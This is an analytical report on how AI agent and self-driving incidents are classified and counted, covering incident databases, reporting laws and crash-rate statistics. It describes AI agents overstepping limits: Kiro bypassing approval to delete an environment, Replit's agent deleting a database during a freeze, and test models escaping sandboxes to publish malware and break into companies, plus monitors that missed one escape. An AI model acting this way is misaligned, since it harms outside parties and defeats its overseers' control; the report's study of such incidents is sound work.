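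Wang and colleagues judged each case by what people were doing when the agent failed. In December 2025, an engineer at Amazon's cloud business assigned its coding agent, Kiro, to fix a bug. Production changes normally needed approval from two people, but Kiro inherited the engineer's elevated access and bypassed the requirement. It decided to delete and recreate the environment, and a service in mainland China went down for roughly 13 hours. The system was formally supervised, but Wang and colleagues gave the incident as an example of high autonomy because the supervision didn't happen.

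When two members of the team independently coded the same 139 incidents, their kappa for autonomy was 0.95, so the rule seems easy to apply to published accounts. This is partly because the rule is coarse, with high autonomy covering both an agent whose user approves a plan in advance and one whose user reads a summary afterwards, although only the first user has a chance to stop the harm. The researchers acknowledge this and explain that incident reports rarely contain enough detail for finer levels.

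The 35% is uncertain even as a description of the two databases, because an estimated 228 incidents are missing. The high-autonomy share would be 26% if all of them had low autonomy and 51% if all had high autonomy. Neither extreme is likely, but the study gives no breakdown of the 23 missed cases that would narrow the range.

The figure is also not a safe measure of danger. The incidents date from 2016 to 2026, and the high-autonomy ones fall mostly in the later years, when agents were more capable and more people used them. Wang and colleagues describe their counts as a picture of the public record and draw no conclusions about how often each failure happens. Still, of 60 incidents in which people could see a failure but had no real chance to stop it in time, 54 had high autonomy. In one, a coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds. To find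 such patterns in AIAAIC or the AI Incident Database, researchers would have to classify the incidents on their own.

### The Agent Incident Registry

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes a registry that appeared in September 2026 and records autonomy for every entry. Its 487 records cover events that became public between 2022 and 5 September 2026. The researchers work for a company that sells products for securing agents, which they disclose as a conflict of interest. Such a company has a reason to make agents look dangerous but, to the researchers' credit, much of the paper warns against reading the registry as evidence that they are.

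The compilers gathered 602 candidates from 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, court records and the press, and merged 115 duplicates. They required each remaining record to have a source they had retrieved and a word-for-word quotation from it. They excluded another 52 leads from the statistics because they couldn't retrieve support for them. A second person then reviewed every record but could see the existing labels, so the review doesn't measure how often two people would independently agree.

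Unlike Wang's collection, the registry includes security weaknesses that harmed nobody and excludes deepfakes, studies of biased output and the non-generative software that ranks applicants for jobs or loans. One record concerns researchers who showed in June 2025 that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. The registry classifies this as demonstrated because no source documented harm to a customer. It reserves "realized harm" for events in which a real party suffered a consequence.

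The proportion of records with realized harm depends on which ones qualify. It is 38% for the whole registry, but 24% for the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself took the action. The difference comes partly from 44 records of physical autonomous systems that don't use generative AI, 43 of which involved realized harm. Cases where a person acted on an AI system's output also contribute, since most of them ended in harm.

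### Why the most autonomous agents look the most harmful

Among those 336 records, Kumar and colleagues found realized harm in 8% of the ones about assistants, 8% of the ones about copilots that need approval, 24% for semi-autonomous systems and 54% for fully autonomous ones. These are percentages of records, so they don't by themselves show that full autonomy makes an agent almost seven times as likely to cause harm.

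But the registry also records how each event became public. Some records came from the field, either as attacks in real use or as failures with no attacker. Others came from researchers who reported a vulnerability or demonstrated an attack. Grouping the registry's detailed counts in this way shows where most of the gap comes from:

| Autonomy label | Harm in records from the field | Harm in records from researchers | Harm in all records |
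|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 6 of 7 | 1 of 76 | 7 of 83 (8%) |
| Approval-gated copilot | 2 of 2 | 0 of 23 | 2 of 25 (8%) |
| Semi-autonomous | 40 of 52 | 0 of 117 | 40 of 169 (24%) |
| Fully autonomous | 30 of 33 | 2 of 26 | 32 of 59 (54%) |

Whatever the autonomy label, nearly all records from the field involve harm, and almost none from researchers do. Only 8% of assistant records involve harm because 76 of the 83 came from researchers, compared with 26 of 59 for fully autonomous systems. If assistants had the same mix of sources as fully autonomous systems and kept their own rates of harm within each group, their percentage would rise to about 49%, close to the 54% for full autonomy. This estimate is rough because it relies on just seven assistant records from the field.

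Kumar and colleagues made a similar adjustment for the full catalogue of 487 records, calculating what each autonomy label's percentage would be if its records had reached the public by the same routes as the catalogue as a whole. From least to most autonomous, the adjusted shares were 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%. They no longer rise steadily with autonomy, and semi-autonomous systems have the lowest share. The figures for approval-gated copilots are especially unreliable, because that label has only one record of an attack in real use and two of failures without an attacker.

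Autonomy may still be harmful. An agent that acts alone may do more damage in the field, which would lead to more field reports about it. An adjustment that equalises the share of field reports would remove that effect along with the distortion. To separate the two, a researcher would need data on how much people used each kind of agent, which the registry lacks.

The percentages can also change without any change in the amount of harm. If researchers published 100 new laboratory attacks on fully autonomous agents, none of them harmful, the 54% would fall to 20%. Embrace the Red, a security research site, is already the first source for 75 of the 336 records, and none of those 75 involved realized harm. Without them, the overall share would be 31% instead of 24%.

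Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026), the registry's public site, says it provides no base rates for deployed agents and that its counts "track who publishes, not who gets attacked". It also offers regulators and insurers a record of which events caused harm "at which autonomy levels". A regulator who filtered the site by autonomy and compared the percentages would see the misleading 8% and 54% but not the table that explains them.

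### One deletion, several labels

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a company founder's live production database. The founder had repeatedly told the agent not to make changes and had declared a freeze on code and actions. He learned of the deletion after it was complete.

Wang and colleagues coded the deletion as high autonomy. Kumar and colleagues coded it as semi-autonomous, because the agent issued several consequential commands without approval for each, but within a coding task that a user had given it. They reserve "fully autonomous" for cases like a bot that continually chose and published posts with no human check. The deletion would probably be Level 1 on CSET's scale, since the founder does not seem to have been watching at the time.

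The two teams agree about the facts but differ over whether the initial request matters. Wang's team considers an agent highly autonomous when the user only delegates, whereas the same delegation keeps an agent out of the registry's top category.

The effect on totals can be large. Suppose a coding agent wrongly deletes files in 100 separate incidents, always while working on a task its user had assigned:

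| What the user was doing | Incidents | CSET | Wang and colleagues | Agent Incident Registry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each command | 30 | Level 3 | Low | Approval-gated copilot |
| Watching, with automatic approval | 40 | Level 2 | High | Semi-autonomous |
| Away, with automatic approval | 30 | Level 1 | High | Semi-autonomous |

The most autonomous category contains 30 incidents on CSET's scale, 70 on Wang's and none in the registry. These placements involve some judgment. Wang's team treats a user's involvement in every contribution as a sign of low autonomy, but a user's approval of an agent's proposals as a sign of high autonomy. A user who approves each command meets both criteria. CSET's Level 2 requires that the person watching can override the system in real time. If the deletion takes nine seconds, an annotator might reasonably decide that the 40 users who were watching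 could not override it, and move those incidents to Level 1.

### A Level 2 crash with high autonomy

Wang and colleagues' collection also includes a fatal 2016 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry crossing the road. Autopilot had been on for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes. The driver's hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time, despite seven visual and six audible warnings.

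Wang's team cites this crash as a high-autonomy case, in which months of good performance had led the driver to stop supervising. US regulators class Autopilot as a Level 2 system, so NHTSA would count a similar crash today as a driver-assistance crash. Both labels are defensible, since NHTSA's is based on the system's design and Wang's on what the driver did. The driver's 25 seconds of contact with the wheel strongly suggests that he wasn't supervising, but doesn't prove it, because a driver can watch the road without touching the wheel.

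Anyone who added Wang's high-autonomy incidents to a national count of Level 2 crashes could count the same death twice, once as caused by an autonomous agent and once as a failure of human supervision.

Pustozerova and colleagues propose a template for reporting security incidents that records designed and observed autonomy separately, as "theoretical autonomy" and "effective autonomy". The Tesla crash and the Kiro outage would both have a low value for theoretical autonomy and a high value for effective autonomy. A researcher could then count incidents by either measure and would know which one had produced the total. Pustozerova's group regards how to document autonomy in practice as an unsolved problem, partly because autonomy can vary from one action to the next.

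A public database could easily add fields for whether safeguards worked and how much access the agent had to tools, but they would be hard to fill in. For 390 of the Agent Incident Registry's 487 records, public sources did not reveal whether safeguards had worked, and the tool access field is blank in all 487. The companies that run the agents are more likely to have that information, but editors who work from news stories cannot make them provide it.

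## Tests and internal use: what mandatory AI incident reporting covers

A law can force a company to hand over information that the editors of an incident database cannot get, such as an agent's logs and permissions. But product laws mostly apply once a product reaches the market, and an agent can harm outsiders before then. Whether that harm is counted in official figures depends partly on what the law treats as deployment.

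### When a system counts as deployed

Under the EU's AI Act, a company places a system or model on the market when it first makes it available in the EU. It puts a system into service when it supplies the system for first use, or starts using it itself in the EU, for its intended purpose. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, and excludes access given mainly for development or evaluation.

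Suppose an AI company gives a new coding agent to 1,000 of its engineers in San Francisco and Dublin six months before selling it. The company hasn't deployed the agent under California's definition, because no third party has it, but it may have put the agent into service in Dublin, where a company's own use can count.

Companies also test agents before anyone uses them for work. A chatbot that only produces text can hardly harm outsiders during a test unless someone passes the text on, but an agent can run code and log in to other computers, so it can harm outsiders before its release if the test environment isn't sealed. US crash rules largely avoid this problem by classifying a prototype car as the product its maker intends it to become.

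### Four reporting rules

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) found that only China and the EU had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI by July 2025. California and New York were still considering bills, and both have since enacted them, New York's as the RAISE Act.

| Rule | What must be reported | Autonomy in the trigger? | Tests and internal use | Status in December 2026 |
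|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious harm from a high-risk AI system | No | Exempts most tests before release; a company's own use can count | Applies on paper, but the high-risk rules are delayed |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm or a serious cybersecurity breach involving one of the most advanced general-purpose models | No | Disputed | Underlying duty enforceable since August |
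| California SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" | In part | Both can count | In force since January |
| New York RAISE Act | Largely the same as California | In part | Both can count | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

None of the four requires a report to state how autonomously the system was acting.

Article 73 covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. It has applied since 2 August 2026, but as Pustozerova and colleagues explain, the EU has postponed its requirements for high-risk systems. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The Act defines high-risk systems in the same chapter as those requirements, so Article 73 may have very little to apply to until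 then. It also requires providers to report harm, not compromise alone, so they don't have to report a weakness that researchers have only demonstrated.

The code of practice is voluntary, but it details a binding duty on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the dangers of the most capable models. These providers report incidents to the Commission's AI Office, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. A 2025 draft, quoted in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, asked for "the chain of events" behind an incident and a root cause analysis. A good answer would probably show whether a person had approved the harmful action, but a regulator would have to extract that from the text before counting incidents.

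California requires developers to report four kinds of incident. Two are loss of control over a model and unauthorised access to its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), if they cause death or bodily injury. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from certain kinds of event. Only the fourth requires no harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test meant to provoke it does not count.

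Autonomy matters because the definition of catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. If a model acting alone caused $2 billion in damage, the attack could be a critical safety incident in California, but it might not be one if a criminal had directed the model step by step and caused the same damage. People could also dispute whether an attacker who clicked "approve" without reading provided meaningful oversight.

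California requires the developer to say whether an incident involved internal use of the model, so the state could count those incidents separately. New York's legislature originally approved a broader reporting trigger, which included a model autonomously doing something no user had requested, if this was evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. Amendments in 2026 replaced it with wording close to California's, though New York gives developers 72 hours to report instead of California's 15 days.

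### Models that left their tests

Several companies disclosed in 2026 that models under test had entered real outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, describes four cases:

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in PyPI, a public repository of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model went on to enter a security company's database.
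- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target of its exercise. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into the accounts of unrelated third parties, then stopped when it concluded that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems in January 2026 after it was unable to abort its task.

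In all four, the model was instructed to find a hidden piece of information in a simulated network and told there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The models worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours per run with no human turns in between, so their observed autonomy was very high. The actual configuration also let them reach far more than the company intended.

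The number of incidents depends on whether runs are counted separately or grouped. The Opus 4.7 case counts as one incident but consisted of four runs that attacked the same target, so the four incidents involved seven runs. The number also depends on how thoroughly the company searches. Anthropic reported three incidents on 30 July after reviewing 141,006 runs. That search had missed some transcripts, and the fourth incident turned up in August. A scan of about 481 million transcripts then found no others of similar severity.

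The total of four leaves out a case from the UK AI Security Institute's testing. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model then took unauthorised actions online. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Google said in September that a Gemini model had accessed three companies' systems during a test (Soares, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026). Someone compiling incident statistics could count Google's case as one test or three breaches.

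### Which counts would include them

| Law or database | Would Anthropic's four incidents count? |
|---|---|
| OECD monitor | Probably, though perhaps as only two events |
| AI Incident Database | Yes, if its editors list them separately |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | No |
| EU code of practice | Disputed |
| California SB 53 | Probably not |
| New York RAISE Act | Not yet in force, and probably not afterwards |

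The OECD's definition of an incident covers an AI system's development as well as its use, so a test can qualify. The harm is clearest in the Opus 4.7 case, where the model deleted a company's records. The internal research model stopped, so its case is less clear, and the OECD's classifier might label it a hazard. The monitor could also count the three incidents announced in July as one event and the September announcement as another.

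The AI Incident Database accepts harm and near harm, so all four qualify. Some of its records also state whether an incident happened during development or deployment, according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*. An analyst could use those records to separate tests from public use. Wang's team excluded research on undeployed systems, but it is unclear whether that would exclude a test that harmed a real company.

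California's law has no general exemption for tests, but its threshold is too high for these cases. Anthropic reported no deaths or injuries, and the damage it described is far below $1 billion. Anthropic also found that Claude never tried to conceal evidence of its actions, which makes the deception trigger hard to meet. The EU's threshold is much lower, since deleting a company's records might count as serious harm to property, but EU law may not apply to tests. An agent can therefore break into several organisations without clearly triggering a mandatory report in either place.

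### The research exemption

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model or system reaches the market or enters service. This exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as temporarily testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. Anthropic had planned a simulation, so its tests do not fit that definition easily. The British institute's test comes closer to the definition because it deliberately used the live internet, though an evaluation of hacking ability may not be a test of the model's intended purpose.

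The European Commission is nevertheless preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the investigations could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said it had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The AI Office sent the requests after judging the companies' voluntary documents insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Fines could reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

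Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argues that the Act clearly does not cover testing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes him as calling it "a bit of a stretch" to say that an agent entered service by escaping. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market, and said this had happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

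The Commission has also taken a broader position, telling Soares that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks runs from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. Soares also reports that the EU has acknowledged OpenAI failed to submit a required report on an incident in May, when its models left a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public software repository. If that report was mandatory, at least some test incidents already belong in the official count.

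Scannell's argument about the words "put into service" is stronger than the Commission's, because an escaped agent has no customer or intended use outside the test. The Commission's case is easier to defend if it concerns the company's precautions. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That argument wouldn't require showing that the escaped agent was a product. The exemption may still rule it out, since it covers testing of models as well as systems.

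The outcome could greatly change the official figures. Suppose ten models escape from tests and do equally serious damage, and three of the escapes affect the EU market. On Scannell's reading, none is reportable. On the official's reading, three are, and if the duty follows the model throughout its life, all ten might be. The official's reading also makes the count depend on who the victims are, which is unrelated to how well the companies contain their models.

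### What a report on an agent should contain

Ezell and colleagues separate what should go into every report from what companies should keep in case an investigator asks. Their proposals in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* fall under three headings:

| | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or the parts that are not sensitive | Full inputs, outputs and reasoning, with times |
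| The system | Exact version, runtime settings, links to public documents | Training details and a log of changes |
| Tools | What each tool let the agent do, and what access it needed | What the agent tried to do, how it got access, and any errors |

For severe incidents, they also want developers to be able to give investigators secure access to the model itself, so that investigators can reconstruct what happened. Anthropic's experience supports this. In July it described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept referring to the internet as a simulation in their written reasoning. It later re-ran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript with stronger signs that the targets were real. The model still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In September Anthropic concluded that the models had shown biased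 reasoning and recklessness, and that it should not have relied so heavily on Claude's stated beliefs.

An official who classified the incidents by cause in July would therefore have used an explanation the company abandoned within weeks. Short deadlines help warn other potential victims, but the official record needs to allow for corrections.

Pustozerova and colleagues, drawing on 23 experts, list 17 elements for reports on security incidents. These include the autonomy an agent's design allowed and the autonomy it exercised, the tools it could use and the tools it did use, and the planned and actual arrangement of any group of agents. The list also includes the chain of delegation, which shows whether a person or another agent started the task and whose permissions the agent was using.

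These distinctions would have made Anthropic's cases easier to describe. The test was designed to let Claude act freely inside a simulated network and gave it no authority outside, but Claude acted freely in both. A form with one box for autonomy would be marked "high" and would omit the most important fact, that Claude acted freely where nobody had meant to allow it.

Logs may also be deleted before anyone looks for them. The AI Act requires logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months. The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January and came to light in August, so a company that kept its logs for only six months could have lost the evidence. The period is shorter for many ordinary customers. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that its agreements with some customers meant it stored nothing.

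### Confidentiality, privacy and burden

Full logs can contain customers' messages, passwords and trade secrets. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that someone could attack a company to make it reveal secrets in its incident report. They suggest replacing free text with categories broad enough that each covers several incidents.

That would protect companies and their customers, but it could make the statistics much less useful. Wang's team and the insurance researchers both relied on written accounts to classify events or decide whether to count them. A reasonable compromise is to give regulators the full account and publish the categories, including separate ones for designed and observed autonomy. California has chosen more secrecy, exempting incident reports from its public records law and planning to publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027.

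Fear of punishment can also keep incidents out of the count. Wei and Heim reviewed reporting in nine safety-critical industries and found that systems rarely combine learning from accidents with holding companies to account, because people report less freely to an agency that may fine them. They suggest running separate systems for the two purposes. European aviation rules make some reports mandatory and others voluntary, but give people who report some protection by removing identifying details and treating them non-punitively. The AI Office would find it harder to offer such protection, because it both receives reports about general-purpose models and enforces the rules on them.

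Finding incidents is more work than filling in the form to report them. The first stage of Anthropic's widest scan flagged 9.2 million of its 481 million transcripts, about 2%. Reading them at one minute each would have taken people about 153,000 hours, so Anthropic had Claude do it. But automated review can miss incidents. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. A smaller developer with fewer records and cheaper monitors might miss incidents and honestly report none.

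## What the counts can show and how regulators use them

A developer that reports no incidents may have a safe agent, poor monitoring or few customers. To tell these apart, a regulator needs to know the exposure, which is the amount of use in which an incident could have happened. Dividing the number of incidents by the exposure gives a rate. If one robotaxi fleet has 20 crashes in 1 million miles and another has 50 in 10 million, the second fleet has more crashes but only a quarter of the crash rate.

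Whoever calculates a crash rate has to sort the crashes and the miles by the same rule. If crashes with a safety driver on board count as autonomous, miles with a safety driver on board have to count as well. Otherwise the calculation divides one group's crashes by another group's miles.

### Moving crashes without moving miles

In this invented case, a carmaker sells cars with an autonomous mode and a supervised mode. Its customers drive 10 million miles in autonomous mode and have 30 crashes, or 3 per million miles. They drive 40 million miles in supervised mode and have 60 crashes, or 1.5 per million miles, half the autonomous rate.

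Ten of the 60 supervised crashes happened within 30 seconds of a handover from autonomous mode. NHTSA would class those ten as ADS crashes because it classifies a crash by the highest-level system engaged in the 30 seconds before it. A researcher might apply NHTSA's rule to the crashes but use the carmaker's mileage figures, which are split by the mode in use at the time. Autonomous mode would then have 40 crashes in 10 million miles, and supervised mode would have 50 in 40 million. The autonomous crash rate would rise from 2 to 3.2 times the supervised rate.

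To be consistent, the researcher would also have to move the miles driven in the 30 seconds after each handover. At 60 mph, that is half a mile each time. A handover every five autonomous miles would mean 2 million handovers and 1 million miles to move.

| Treatment of the 10 handover crashes | Autonomous crashes per million miles | Supervised crashes per million miles | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
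| Supervised | 30 ÷ 10 = 3.0 | 60 ÷ 40 = 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Autonomous, without their miles | 40 ÷ 10 = 4.0 | 50 ÷ 40 = 1.25 | 3.2 |
| Autonomous, with their miles | 40 ÷ 11 = 3.6 | 50 ÷ 39 = 1.3 | 2.8 |
| Separate category, with their miles | 30 ÷ 10 = 3.0 | 50 ÷ 39 = 1.3 | 2.3 |

The missing miles matter less when handovers are rare. With one handover every 50 miles, only 100,000 miles would have to be moved, and the consistent ratio would still be about 3.2. Almost all of the increase would then come from the decision to attribute handover crashes to autonomous mode, which is a matter of judgment.

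The separate category is the most useful of the four because a regulator would learn from it that handovers are the dangerous part, which the figures of 2 and 3.2 don't show. It has 10 crashes in 1 million miles, more than three times the autonomous rate.

A confidence interval would not reveal the problem. With 30 and 60 crashes, the usual 95% interval around the ratio of 2 runs from about 1.3 to 3.1, which does not include 3.2. The interval accounts for chance variation in the number of crashes, but not for crashes recorded in the wrong column.

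IIHS, the insurers' road safety institute, had to avoid this mistake when comparing Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which summarises the study by Teoh and colleagues, reports that Waymo vehicles had 89 crashes serious enough for a police report. Of these, 64 happened in driverless operation and 25 while a person was supervising. The researchers used only the 64 because Waymo's published mileage for the period, about 50 million, covers only driverless trips. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), this gave 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% below the human rate of 4.06. Dividing all 89 crashes by the driverless miles would have given 1.78, which is 56% below the human rate.

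### What Waymo's 82% includes

Waymo's own comparison, which covers more driving, found that its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

The miles are "rider-only", which Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues define as having no human driver, either in the vehicle or remote. A remote adviser can still help, so some of these miles may involve human assistance. Waymo counts 271.3 million rider-only miles up to June 2026, in five areas. The comparison covers only surface streets, because Waymo has driven too little on freeways for a separate freeway comparison. The mileage total is not broken down by road type. If it includes some freeway miles but the crash count leaves out freeway crashes, Waymo's rate is slightly too low.

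Waymo takes its crash data from the reports it files under NHTSA's order. It counts any crash with an alleged injury, whoever was at fault, but leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its vehicle or the vehicle was properly parked. Police records don't count such vehicles either, so the same rule applies to both sets of data. As a result, if a robotaxi brakes for no reason and two cars behind it hit each other but not the robotaxi, Waymo doesn't count the injuries.

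Restricting the comparison to injuries makes it fairer, because Waymo reports many collisions so minor that few human drivers would report them. In 41% of its reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph.

Waymo starts its human benchmark with police-reported crashes and estimated mileage in the counties where it operates. The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) matched vehicle type, road type and location in the same way. Waymo then raises the human injury rate, because NHTSA estimates that about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since crowded districts tend to have more crashes per mile.

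If Waymo corrected for unreported crashes by dividing the police figure by 0.68, the human rate without that correction would be about 2.6 per million miles instead of 3.77, and the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. But Waymo also compares crashes in which an air bag deployed in any vehicle, without such a correction, and the reduction is again 82%.

The benchmark counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, which is the right unit because a typical crash involves nearly two vehicles. In 2022, the national rates per million miles were 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles. If Waymo's cars crashed at exactly the national rate of 3.3, a researcher who compared that figure with the 1.9 would wrongly conclude that they crashed 74% more often than average.

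The overall percentage also depends on where the cars drive:

| Area | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

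At these rates, human drivers covering the same miles would have had more than half of their injury crashes in San Francisco, which accounts for 30% of the miles. If Waymo did a larger share of its driving in Los Angeles, the overall reduction would fall even with no change in how well the cars drove in each city.

The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, which is appropriate for measuring the effect on today's roads but makes it an easier standard than a sober, attentive driver. It also does not adjust for time of day. Robotaxis sometimes travel empty between passengers, with nobody inside to be hurt. This probably explains only a small part of the result, since air bags deploy in empty cars too and the air-bag figures show a similar reduction. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so older miles may be weak evidence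 about today's cars. Waymo replied that recent miles make up most of the total.

IIHS's analysis of 2021 to 2024 is a useful check on Waymo's. It found 81% fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's figure, although it used different criteria and fewer miles. IIHS still relied on Waymo for the mileage and most of the crash details. Together, the two analyses are strong evidence that Waymo's driverless cars injure fewer people per mile than local drivers do on the same kinds of streets. This finding does not extend to freeways, other companies' vehicles or Level 2 systems.

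Other companies' crash rates are unknown. Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that voluntarily releases its driverless mileage, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026).

### Why agents have no equivalent of miles

Miles work well for measuring car crash rates because odometers record them, governments estimate them for human drivers, and each mile on a city street offers a broadly similar opportunity to crash. AI agents have no such unit. Suppose agents A and B each wrongly delete files in 10 incidents. Agent A has run 100,000 sessions of about 10 actions each, and Agent B has run 20,000 sessions of about 200 actions each. Agent B has five times as many incidents per session as Agent A but only a quarter as many per action. Both rates are correct, and which one to use depends on whether a customer cares about the risk of each job or of each command.

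Even with an agreed unit, comparing supervised and unsupervised agents requires knowing how much each is used. Suppose 60 of 100 incidents happened with automatic approval on. If users turned it on in 40% of sessions, the incident rate with automatic approval would be 2.25 times the rate without it. If they turned it on in 20%, the rate would be six times as high as without it. Anthropic found percentages close to these for experienced and new users of Claude Code, respectively, but no one has published a figure for agents in general. Without usage data, the Agent Incident Registry's percentages for each autonomy label cannot be turned into risks either.

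Companies could supply some of this information, since they log how customers use their products. But Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) report in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that for most kinds of AI harm, usage data either does not exist or is not public. They also point out that attackers do not disclose what they do and that failed attacks go unreported. It is therefore hard to tell from a count of successful cyberattacks by agents how many were attempted.

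Measuring the rate of a rare harm takes many tasks or miles. If an agent completes 10,000 tasks without a serious incident, its developer can say with 95% confidence only that the rate of serious incidents is below about 3 in 10,000. With 1 million incident-free tasks, the limit falls to about 3 in a million. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has not driven enough miles to detect a difference.

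### Working with weak data

In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) examine the measurement validity of such records, meaning whether the numbers measure what people use them to claim. They conclude that neither California's disengagement reports nor NHTSA's crash files can show by themselves that one company's system is safer than another's. A study that includes mileage can support a comparison, but only for the conditions it has matched.

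Their remedy is an "evaluation contract", which states in advance what ability a claim concerns, which outcome measures it, what counts as exposure, where the system operates, how the data were produced and what the system is compared with. For Waymo, the contract would read something like "injury crashes per driverless mile on surface streets in five areas, from company reports, compared with average local drivers". A claim that autonomous vehicles are safer than people would go beyond those terms. The contract makes such overreach easier to spot, though it adds no data.

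Mengesha and colleagues instead estimate whether harm is growing faster than exposure. In their worked example, they estimate that conversations in which American users sought support from chatbots about suicide or self-harm rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. Those in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose by about two-thirds, from 2.4 million to 4 million, but fell from 60% to 33% of the total.

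The fall from 60% to 33% largely reflects OpenAI's own test results, averaged over the year. The researchers had no direct count of harmful responses, so they multiplied their estimate of conversations by the rate of undesired responses that OpenAI's published tests implied, and assumed that other companies' chatbots behaved similarly. Those tests used challenging conversations, so the true rates could be lower. The researchers give their classification, "mitigating", a probability of only 59%. The example still shows how a count can rise while each use becomes safer. Their framework also lets an analyst answer "unclassifiable" when the data can't support a trend, as the researchers did for cyberattacks and deepfake scams.

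In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) borrow from epidemic monitoring to place each type of AI incident in one of six phases, from no known occurrence, through rapid expansion, to rare and mitigated. To test this approach, they compared autonomous-vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database, which come mostly from the press, with the collision reports that companies must file in California.

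The monthly counts in the two records were only weakly correlated (0.12), and the phases they implied matched in 15% of months, when chance alone would produce about 10%. The records must differ partly because California's reports include minor scrapes while journalists prefer dramatic crashes. Even so, a government with only the press record would have misjudged most of the phases. The researchers conclude that experts should decide on the phase, using the statistics as one input.

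They also found that the number of incidents in the database stayed flat while incidents per autonomous mile in California appeared to fall. That decline could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27), so it is weak evidence of an improvement, but it does show why exposure data are useful.

The researchers in the study applied a definition of autonomy when they considered how experts would interpret the record. They dropped all the incidents involving Teslas, on the grounds that people were supervising the cars. That rule would also exclude the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, since the car had a safety driver, yet that crash is one of the events behind the surges they identified. Wang and colleagues, in contrast, coded a fatal Tesla crash as high autonomy because the driver had stopped supervising.

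### Do definitions distort regulation?

If definitions can change statistics this much, they may also distort evidence-based policies. The argument is that regulators act on counts, the counts depend on where someone draws the line between autonomous and supervised systems, and companies can influence which side their systems fall on.

NHTSA began investigating Avride after 16 crashes, which supports the idea that regulators act on counts. The strongest objection is that regulators, including NHTSA, mostly use reports to find defects, not to estimate rates. One well-described crash may be enough to find a defect, regardless of how many miles other cars have driven safely.

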